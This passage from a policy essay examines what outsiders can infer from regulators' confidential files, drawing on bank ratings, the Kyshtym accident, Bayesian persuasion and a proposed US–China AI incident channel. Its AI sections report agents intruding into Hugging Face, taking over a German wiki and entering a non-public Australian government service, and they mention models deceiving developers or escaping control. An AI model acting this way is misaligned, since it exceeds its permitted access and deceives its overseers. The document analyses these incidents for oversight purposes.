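DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (1998), in *The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors*, measured how much of a rating outsiders could have worked out for themselves. They used 3,992 examinations of 1,079 national banks from 1986 to 1995 and proceeded in three steps:

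1. They predicted each rating from seven figures that anyone could calculate from the bank's public accounts, such as its profits, its debts and its share of overdue loans.
2. They treated the difference between the actual rating and the prediction as the examiners' private information. A bank with a worse rating than its accounts implied had hidden bad news.
3. They tested whether this private information was related to the extra interest that investors demanded on the bonds of 61 parent companies.

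Estimates from the public figures matched the actual rating 79% of the time. That rate is impressive, but it somewhat overstates how much the figures reveal, because ratings clustered around 2 and guessing 2 for every bank would often have been right too. The study's summary statistics imply that the public figures explained only about half of the variation in ratings. DeYoung and colleagues left four numbers out of their published equation because readers could have used them to estimate any bank's confidential rating.

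A typical increase in the examiners' private bad news was associated with a rise of about 0.28 percentage points in the interest premium, or 13% of the average premium. Bad news from a recent examination also helped predict how the premium would change over the next nine months, so bondholders had not yet taken all of it into account. Private good news had no such effect.

But confidential files also go out of date. Cole and Gunther, cited by DeYoung and colleagues, found that a CAMEL rating predicted bank distress better than public accounts did when it was less than six months old, but worse once it was older. A foreign observer who obtained an old safety file might therefore learn less from it than from current public evidence.

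### How publication changed enforcement

Examination ratings are still secret, but since 1989 the US law FIRREA has required bank regulators to publish their formal enforcement orders. Jordan, Rosengren and Peek studied how markets reacted when regulators disclosed such orders against troubled banks during the banking crisis that followed. They found that disclosure did not destabilize the banks and made it easier for investors to put pressure on them. An order can help investors do that only if it adds to what they already understood from the bank's accounts.

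Publication also changed how regulators acted. Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, compared orders from before and after the law took effect. They first had to develop a new way to find orders from the years of secrecy, which they described in an earlier draft, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (2019). Once regulators had to publish, they issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on publicly visible signs of trouble. Their orders also became longer and more complex, and contained more standard phrases.

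These changes made it easier for outsiders to see that a regulator was worried, but probably harder to work out what it had found. If a regulator acts mainly on problems that are already visible, outsiders learn less from its order about the confidential part of the file. They also learn less from boilerplate, because the same paragraph could describe many different banks.

When a regulator acts more often, each action can also become weaker evidence of a serious problem. As an invented example, suppose 10% of banks have a serious hidden problem, and a regulator working in secret issues orders against 40% of those and 2% of the rest. Anyone who learned of an order could put the chance of a serious problem at 69%. If the regulator then has to publish its orders and starts issuing them against 60% of the banks with serious problems and 10% of the rest, an order implies a chance of only 40%.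 The absence of an order becomes slightly more reassuring, since it lowers the chance to 4.7% instead of 6.4%. An observer therefore can't apply a regulator's old track record once the rules on publicity change.

FIRREA also strengthened regulators' powers in 1989, during a banking crisis, so publicity may not have caused all the changes. However, Kleymenova and Tomy found that regulators intervened sooner and more often in counties where more people read newspapers. Since the crisis and the new powers affected the whole country, this pattern supports the idea that regulators were responding to public attention.

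Publishing orders may also have made them look more accurate than they were. Chicago Booth's *Teamwork Counts More for Men Than Women* summarizes a 2020 draft in which banks that received an order after the law changed were 36 to 45% more likely to fail than banks that received one before, and failed nearly nine months sooner. Kleymenova and Tomy argue that depositors read about the orders and withdrew their money. If so, a bank's failure after an order doesn't prove that examiners had found severe problems, because the publicity may have contributed to the failure. This is compatible with the less alarming findings of Jordan and colleagues, since individual banks can fail faster without causing a wider panic.

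### Reconstructing the Kyshtym accident

On 29 September 1957, radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Ural Mountains. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989, according to IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers. Until then, foreigners had to infer what had happened.

The first reports correctly said that something had gone wrong but misidentified what had happened. In April 1958, the Danish newspaper *Berlingske Tidende* reported that a "catastrophic accident" had spread fallout over the Soviet Union. It linked the accident to nuclear weapons tests and suggested that the accident was why Moscow had just suspended them.

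The case got little attention until 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet geneticist living in England, wrote in *New Scientist* that buried nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals and killed hundreds of people. Sir John Hill, who chaired Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as rubbish. But Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel, said he had driven through the area around 1960 and seen empty land, the chimneys of destroyed houses, and road signs warning drivers not to stop.

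Medvedev then looked for evidence in Soviet scientific journals. He reasoned that if a large area was contaminated, Soviet biologists would want to study it. They had published many articles on how radioactive substances move through plants and animals, usually without saying where they had worked or how the radiation got there. Medvedev used the species they listed to work out the location. No single article revealed the accident, but together they pointed to a large contaminated area east of Kyshtym.

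In *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979), Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach of Oak Ridge National Laboratory applied the same approach to more than 150 Soviet articles. They also compared Soviet maps from before and after the accident and found that the names of some 30 small communities had disappeared. In a version published in *Science* the next year, Trabalka and colleagues dated the accident to the winter of 1957 to 1958. They suggested that it might have resulted from outdated methods of storing nuclear waste and separating radioactive cesium from it.

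The agreement between Medvedev and Oak Ridge was weaker confirmation than it seemed. Both had used the same journals and started from some of the same witnesses' accounts, so a mistake in that material could have misled both.

Experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico looked at the evidence and reached a different conclusion. Soran and Stillman (1982), in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, accepted that there was a contaminated area but rejected the idea that a waste accident had caused it. They blamed years of carelessness and offered an innocent explanation, or at least a less dramatic one, for each clue:

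- The plant had probably let radioactive cooling water run into the Techa, a river with about a thousandth of the flow of the Columbia River, which served a similar American plant at Hanford.
- Acid fumes from a smokestack could have killed the vegetation.
- Officials might have moved farmers away from the polluted river and burned their houses to stop them from returning, which would explain the chimneys.
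- A newer map showed dams, canals and ponds that were missing from an older one, which suggested that engineers had tried to contain pollution in the river.

Most of these clues, including the empty villages and the poisoned river, would have been about as likely after an explosion as without one, so they gave almost no reason to prefer either theory. Soran and Stillman had shown that an area could become contaminated without a sudden disaster, but they went further and called a disaster improbable. They also relied heavily on the assumption that the Soviets had copied Hanford.

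They came close to the truth at one point, when they considered whether waste containing ammonium nitrate had dried out in a pond and exploded chemically. According to the Soviet account, the waste was in a storage tank whose cooling had failed. It dried out, and the nitrate and acetate salts left behind exploded.

| Claim | Who made it | What the Soviet disclosure and later records showed |
|---|---|---|
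| A large area near Kyshtym was contaminated | Medvedev, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | Correct |
| The accident was in the winter of 1957–58 | Oak Ridge | Slightly late; it was in September 1957 |
| Buried waste erupted like a volcano | Medvedev | Right about the waste, but it was in a cooled tank |
| A weapons test went wrong | *Berlingske Tidende* | Wrong |
| Routine pollution was to blame, not a waste accident | Los Alamos | Wrong about the explosion, but the plant had also polluted the Techa |
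| At least 50 million curies of radioactivity escaped | An early reconstruction from Soviet ecology papers | Too high; the tank released about 20 million, most of which fell nearby |
| Hundreds of people died | Medvedev | Unconfirmed; the Soviet account reported no deaths from the blast |

Both rival theories were partly right. Mayak had dumped waste into the Techa for years, and in 1967 wind blew radioactive dust from the exposed bed of a lake it used for waste, much as Soran and Stillman had imagined. They were wrong to treat evidence of one problem as evidence against another.

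The last row of the table is the hardest to judge, because the 1989 disclosure was the Soviet government's own account, and the government had an interest in reporting few victims. Radiation can also cause cancers decades later that doctors cannot trace to one event. Even after a government opens its files, they may not contain some of what outsiders most want to know.

### Detecting trouble and diagnosing it

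Across these cases, outsiders were generally better at detecting that something was wrong than at identifying what it was. The table lists the results, but the percentages are not comparable between rows because the measures differ.

| Case | Did outsiders detect trouble? | Did they learn what it was? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug rejections, 2008–2013 | Usually: companies announced 50 of 61 | Rarely: 14% of the FDA's statements |
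| Refusals to review a drug application | Rarely: companies disclosed 16% | Very rarely: 5% of the reasons |
| Problem banks before a downgrade | No better than chance: 12 of 22 | Little sign of it in the press |
| Bank ratings, estimated from public accounts | Often: 79% of ratings correct | Only in part: about half of the variation |
| Kyshtym | Yes, within months | Experts disagreed for decades |

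Outsiders could easily detect trouble only when someone had to disclose information or when the trouble left traces that others could find. Listed drug companies had to answer to investors, and banks had to publish accounts. At Kyshtym, the contamination lasted for decades and scientists wrote about it. Outsiders rarely learned of trouble where these conditions were missing, as with private drug companies.

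Identifying the specific problem was harder because many problems produce the same outward sign. A rejected drug might be dangerous, ineffective or made in a dirty factory. To tell these apart, outsiders needed either the regulator's reasons or a long record of earlier cases.

These cases are also a biased sample for judging accuracy. Kyshtym is famous because the outsiders who suspected a disaster turned out to be right. Nobody has a list of the rumored accidents that foreign experts investigated but that never happened, so one success shows that such reconstruction can work, but not how often it does.

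### What carries over to AI

AI incidents that affect other organizations should be the easiest to detect. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems, and independent researchers found the agents' posts on the German wiki. Both incidents left evidence on systems that OpenAI did not control, much as the Kyshtym accident contaminated the land around the plant. A model that deceives its developer inside the company's network may leave nothing for outsiders to find, even though California's law treats such deception as one of the most serious kinds of incident.

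In the bank studies, problems that examiners found often became public when banks corrected their accounts. An AI regulator's concerns might similarly lead a developer to revise a published safety framework or test result. Such a revision would be weaker evidence than a bank's loan losses, because banks must follow accounting rules on what to record and when, while AI developers have much more freedom over what they publish.

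Analysts cannot yet repeat the work of DeYoung and colleagues for AI. If six covered developers each sent California a summary every three months, the state would receive 24 a year and would need more than 160 years to collect as many as the 3,992 bank examinations in that study. Researchers would also need someone to grade the filings on a common scale, as examiners do for banks.

Market prices are not much help either. Many AI developers have no publicly traded shares or bonds whose prices could react to news. Where a developer belongs to a large listed company, such as Google's parent Alphabet, the share price also depends on advertising, cloud computing and much else, so a confidential report about one model would probably move it too little to notice. Private developers also face less pressure to disclose information to investors publicly, and the refuse-to-file letters show how much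 difference that pressure can make.

What analysts learn about a regulator under one set of rules may also be of little use under the next. The FDA promised in September 2025 to publish rejection letters promptly, stopped in April 2026 after an unnamed company challenged the policy, and resumed in July, as Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* reported. The lack of new letters that spring resulted from a legal dispute and was not evidence of fewer rejections. AI rules are changing quickly too, as the proposals to widen California's reporting duty show, and may change again before analysts have learned how a regulator behaves under the current ones.

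## How regulators could shape their signals on purpose

A regulator can publish a rule on what it will reveal and when, then follow the rule even when the news is bad. Foreign governments can then interpret its actions correctly without first spending years learning its habits. The rule is a commitment if the regulator cannot quietly drop it.

### Choosing a rule before the news arrives

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out what a sender gains by choosing such a rule before learning the facts. In their example, a prosecutor who wants convictions chooses how to investigate but must honestly report whatever the investigation finds. Although the paper is not about AI, its numbers apply just as well to a regulator and a foreign state.

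Suppose the foreign state thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer is safe. It will take countermeasures, such as blocking the developer's products, unless it puts that chance at 50% or more. The regulator wants it never to do so. The state always takes countermeasures if the regulator says nothing, but holds back in 30% of cases if the regulator always tells the truth.

The regulator can do better than that by announcing that it will say "no concern" about every safe developer and about three in seven unsafe ones, chosen at random. Of 100 developers, 30 are safe and 70 are not, so 30 safe ones and 30 unsafe ones get the phrase. When the state hears "no concern", the chance that the developer is safe is exactly 50%, just enough for the state to hold back. Holding back is rational even though the state knows that half of the reassurances are wrong.

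The state gains nothing from this arrangement, though. Without the rule, it acts against all 100 developers and is right 70 times. With the rule, it acts against 40 developers, all unsafe, and spares 60, of which 30 are safe, so it is again right 70 times. The regulator gets all the benefit, so a wary state should ask for a stricter rule. The table shows the loosest rule that would reassure states with different standards.

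| Confidence the state requires | Unsafe developers that get "no concern" | How often the state holds back | Wrong reassurances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 in 7 | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 1 in 7 | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 1 in 21 | 33% | 10% |
| 100% | None | 30% | None |

A state should require 90% confidence that a developer is safe if wrongly trusting an unsafe one would be nine times as bad for it as needlessly acting against a safe one. Even a state that would settle for 50% has some bargaining power. If it is exactly 50% confident, it loses nothing by acting, so it can plausibly threaten to ignore "no concern" unless the regulator tightens the rule. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example cannot bargain this way.

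The regulator benefits from vagueness only because the state's response jumps at a threshold. If the state tightened its countermeasures in proportion to its doubts, and the regulator cared only about how harsh they were on average, no rule would help. Any honest rule leaves the state's average estimate at 30%, because a rule that lowers the estimate in some cases must raise it in others.

### Why the rule has to bind

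Once a filing arrives, the regulator has a reason to break its promise and say "no concern" even about the 40 developers it had agreed to flag. If the state expects that, it learns nothing from the phrase and goes back to acting every time. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that a sender never gains more without commitment than with it.

They also listed settings where commitment is realistic. A Supreme Court ruling requires US prosecutors to disclose evidence that favors the accused. Researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients if they want a major medical journal to consider it. California's yearly report on AI incidents is partly a commitment of this kind, because a statute requires it but leaves officials much freedom over what to include.

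Many real commitments hold only some of the time. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a central bank that usually issues its official report but sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader wants. A firm deciding how much to invest cannot tell which of the two it is reading.

In the example, if a minister makes the regulator say "no concern" 10% of the time, whatever the filing contains, the three-in-seven rule stops working, because the phrase now implies only a 47% chance that the developer is safe. The regulator can make up for this by being stricter whenever it is free to speak. But if the chance of interference exceeds three in seven, or about 43%, even perfect strictness the rest of the time is not enough, and the state goes from holding back in 60% of cases to never holding back. For a state that requires 90% confidence, this happens once the chance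 of interference passes 1 in 21, so the regulator's assurances become useless if that state suspects even a 5% chance of political interference.

Another weakness is that randomness makes the rule hard to check. An outsider who learns that an unsafe developer got "no concern" cannot tell whether the regulator followed its rule or broke it. A fixed test, such as "we flag every model that has left its testing environment," is much easier to check.

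### How much bank regulators should reveal

The closest practical research concerns stress tests, in which regulators estimate whether banks could survive a severe shock. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) models a bank that gets into trouble if its cash falls below a critical level. The bank can protect itself by selling a risky asset, but buyers will pay only what they think the asset is worth on average.

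In an invented example, three banks have assets worth 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6, and each needs at least 1.0 to survive. If nobody can tell the banks apart, each one's assets sell for the average, 1.0, and all three survive. A regulator that identifies the weak bank ruins it without helping the other two, which would have survived anyway. Economists use the term "Hirshleifer effect" for the way information can destroy insurance.

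In worse times, the assets might be worth 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Silence would leave every bank with 0.8, which is too little, and full disclosure would save only the strongest. The regulator does best by giving the first two banks the same high score and the third a low one, so that the first two banks' assets each sell for 1.0. Goldstein and Leitner found that two scores may not be enough if banks already know their own condition, because a strong bank will refuse to share a score with weak ones unless the price is good. Full disclosure can then be best.

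These results are a weak justification for regulators to be vague about AI. Giving weak banks the same score as strong ones helps because it prevents the weak banks from failing. But a model that can escape its developer's control is just as dangerous when a regulator gives it the same score as a safe one. The argument applies to AI only where the reaction to the news is the main danger, for instance if a government might mistake an accident for an attack.

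Judging by the models, a regulator that publishes scores only in bad times reveals that times are bad when it starts publishing. It would be better off committing to a publication schedule in normal times.

Disclosure has other drawbacks, which Goldstein and Sapra reviewed in 2013. According to Goldstein and Leitner's summary of that review and a later one, disclosure can strengthen market discipline, but banks may tell regulators less and managers may make their accounts look healthier than they are. Investors may also rely too heavily on the official verdict, and regulators may learn less from market prices. Most of these effects have plausible equivalents in AI. Developers could tune models to whatever test the regulator publishes, and allied governments could all rely on one regulator's rating, so a single mistake would mislead them all.

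### Regulators with reputations to protect

Regulators may also keep quiet for their own sake. In a 2013 model by Alan Morrison and Lucy White, closing a bad bank shows depositors that the regulator had let it operate, so they start to doubt the other banks the regulator supervises. Leaving the bad bank open can then be better even for society, because it prevents a panic.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a regulator is competent, that a competent one mistakenly accepts 10% of risk assessments for unsafe models, and that an incompetent one accepts 40%. If the regulator admits to one mistake, the chance that it is competent falls to 27%, and the chance that it would miss another unsafe model rises from 22% to 32%. An official who foresees this might prefer to settle the matter privately with the developer.

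In Joel Shapiro and David Skeie's 2015 model, a bank regulator has two audiences. Depositors may withdraw their money if they think the regulator can't afford to rescue banks, and banks may take more risks if they expect a rescue. A regulator that could easily pay for a rescue may leave a bad bank alone to look tough. AI regulators also have two audiences, since a statement that calms a foreign government may lead developers at home to think they have little to fear. Foreign analysts should therefore be less reassured by a regulator's silence if it has just vouched for a developer. Committing to publish also helps here, because officials who must publish can't keep quiet to save face.

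### Criteria, dates and standard wording

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want governments to verify what AI companies tell them, and several policy researchers have drawn up plans for a US–China incident channel. The other tools below are applications of the theory, not proposals from officials or the economists.

A regulator could start by publishing its criteria for each enforcement step and stating which criterion it applied when it acts. For example, it might label an information request "routine," "after public reports" or "for cause." A foreign state can infer much less about a filing from an action that press coverage may have prompted, and the labels would show which actions those were.

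The regulator could fake this by labeling a worrying request routine. The company would know the label was false but would have no reason to complain about looking good, so companies are a good check only on regulators that exaggerate their concerns.

Publishing criteria also encourages gaming. Leitner and Williams found in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* that banks game a test if the regulator reveals how it works, but that under secrecy they may avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. Some disclosure can still be best, for example if a capital shortfall would not do much harm. A loss of control over a model could be extremely harmful, so an AI regulator should be open about what leads it to act and more guarded about the tests it runs on models.

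Fixed reporting dates require fewer resources. They are useful mostly for what a missed date reveals. Suppose a regulator publishes on time in 98% of ordinary periods but in only 70% of periods when it is withholding serious news. A missed date then has a likelihood ratio of 15 and raises the chance of serious news from 10% to about 63%. Officials could avoid sending this signal by publishing on time and leaving the awkward case for the next period. Fixed dates would also sometimes force them to publish during an investigation, before they understood what had happened.

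Standard wording would prevent arguments like the one over whether OpenAI had reported the takeover of the German wiki. A spokesman could always give the same four facts: the company, the event, the date the report arrived, and whether the company had filed it as mandatory or voluntary. Foreign analysts would not learn how serious the event was, but they would stop looking for hints in the spokesman's choice of words. A false confirmation would be risky because the company could deny it. Officials could cheat more easily by refusing to answer, so the rule must also specify which questions they will answer. The drawback for companies is that they would know every filing could end up in the news.

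A regulator could also state every quarter that it had received no incident reports. It should not say that no incident occurred, because it cannot know that. If it made eight such statements and then skipped the ninth, readers could infer that at least one report had probably come in. This makes the tool powerful but hard to sustain, because the regulator could no longer hide even the existence of a report, and a missing quarterly statement would date the event more closely than a yearly total does. Officials under pressure might decide that an incomplete report did not yet count as "received." Giving the number of reports only in bands, or adding random noise to it, would protect companies better but would make the statement nearly meaningless.

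### Reasons for closing a case, and outside auditors

When a regulator drops a case, outsiders most need to know why. The model may have been safe, the company may have fixed it, the law may not have applied, or the evidence may have been too weak. The first reason should reassure a foreign state, and the second might, but the other two should not.

The EU could give such reasons without a new law. Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission must close proceedings with a formal decision, and it can ask companies to mark any parts that contain secrets. It could then publish the rest. The Commission can also reopen a closed case, for instance because a remedy did not work, a company broke its commitments, the original decision rested on misleading information, or the model's systemic risks changed significantly. Announcing which of these applied would make a reopened case one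 of the most informative signals the Commission could send.

Regulators can easily substitute boilerplate for real reasons, and American bank regulators used more boilerplate once they had to publish their enforcement orders. Real reasons take time to write and give a company's lawyers something to attack. Publishing them may also make settlements harder, since some companies agree to fix a problem only if it stays private.

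Outside auditors could make several of these tools more believable by reading the confidential filings and attesting that the regulator's public summary matches them. California probably receives only a couple of dozen internal-use summaries a year, few enough for an auditor to read them all. The foreign state would learn nothing new about the models, but it would have less reason to suspect that officials had left something out.

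The attestation would cover only what the regulator had received. If a developer had left an incident out of its filing, the auditor would confirm that the summary matched the filing, even though both omitted the incident. The verification that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recommend addresses that gap by testing companies' claims about their risks and safeguards. A foreign state would need both the attestation and this verification.

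It would also ask who picked the auditor, because a firm that depends on the regulator for work has a motive to sign whatever it is given. An auditor from a neutral country would be more convincing abroad, but officials would have to show a foreigner some of the most sensitive documents they hold. California's Legislature might first have to relax the need-to-know rule on internal-use summaries.

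### The US–China incident channel

Governments can also inform each other directly instead of telling the public. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for incidents involving AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence" or SI. The White House text refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese text to "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). According to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the Chinese statement on the summit was one page long and gave few details.

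Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

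Researchers had proposed something similar well before the summit. In 2024, Lawfare published a case for an AI hotline that cited the line Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, gives the most detailed plan. It proposes a voluntary channel for technical facts about malfunctions, stolen models and loss of control, with no discussion of blame. The State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's main contact with frontier developers. China's Foreign Ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration, which already receives Chinese companies' filings.

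Elmgren and Koh also explain why an established channel may fail. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided in 2001. Calls on a separate defense line require 48 hours' notice. They recommend civilian hosts and regular exchanges in quiet periods. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* similarly favors regular meetings with a narrow scope, modeled on the two militaries' talks about encounters at sea.

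China would learn little from the wording of an American alert, but more from its timing. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power utility, Washington would call it an accident whether or not it was one. But a government that planned an attack would rarely warn the victim before the victim had noticed. If early warnings followed 60% of accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks, an early warning would multiply the odds of an accident, as opposed to an attack, by 12. Logs that China could compare with its own would help further. Washington could still fake an alert by promptly disclosing a small incident and keeping quiet about a bigger one.

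Either government might also find that it has nothing to send. The Hugging Face attack fell below California's reporting threshold, and the state doesn't have to pass the reports it does receive to the federal government. Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel anyway. Sending a report reveals a weakness to a rival, and American developers might tell their own government less if they thought their reports could reach the Chinese government.

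Shared criteria would make the channel far more useful. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to find a way to define urgent safety concerns. According to EconoTimes' summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warned that without agreed criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. If both sides had to report every incident that met a written test, each would also learn something when the other reported nothing.

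The channel runs only between Washington and Beijing, so it would not alert other countries to incidents that affect them. OpenAI has said that one such incident occurred in June 2026, when one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, though it found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

### Objections

Security officials could object that any signal helps attackers. If a regulator confirmed that a company had reported an incident, hackers would know where to look, even without technical details. The obvious answer is to delay confirmation, but the delay has to be the same in every case. If a regulator usually confirmed reports within two days but waited 90 days for the dangerous ones, the wait would reveal which ones were dangerous. A uniform delay protects secrets better, but it leaves foreign governments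 uninformed during the weeks when they might most need to act, so a private channel is a better way to inform them during that time.

Candor is harder to protect, because companies that expect publicity have a reason to report less. Suppose developers now report 70 of every 100 incidents, and publicity cuts that to 50. Foreign states might understand those 50 better, but officials would no longer hear about the other 20. Penalties for failing to report can limit this loss where the law clearly requires a report, but they don't help where reporting is voluntary, as it may have been for several of the best-known reports in 2026. A regulator could therefore confirm mandatory reports by name and publish only a combined count of voluntary ones, though this would give companies another reason to argue that a report was voluntary.

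Lawyers will worry that public statements could prejudice cases. A company facing a fine could quote an official's harsh remark as proof that the regulator had already made up its mind, and a company that had received a public "no concern" could use it as a defense. Both risks are smaller if officials stick to procedural facts until a case is over. "We received a report on 3 May" commits the regulator to much less than "companies must get their house in order." The drawback is that foreign states learn the regulator's reasons only after the case ends, possibly years after the event.

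Finally, a rival government may dismiss these signals as propaganda. Yarhi-Milo found in Cold War archives that leaders who already distrust another state tend to explain away its reassuring behavior. But rivals can share an interest in avoiding accidents. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason sustained communication with the United States now matters more. A suspicious reader in Beijing will give most weight to statements that hurt the country making them. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the regulator can reassure the foreign state about 60 developers only because it openly flags the other 40. An American or European regulator that had never published bad news about a company from its own side would be unlikely to be believed when it called another one safe.
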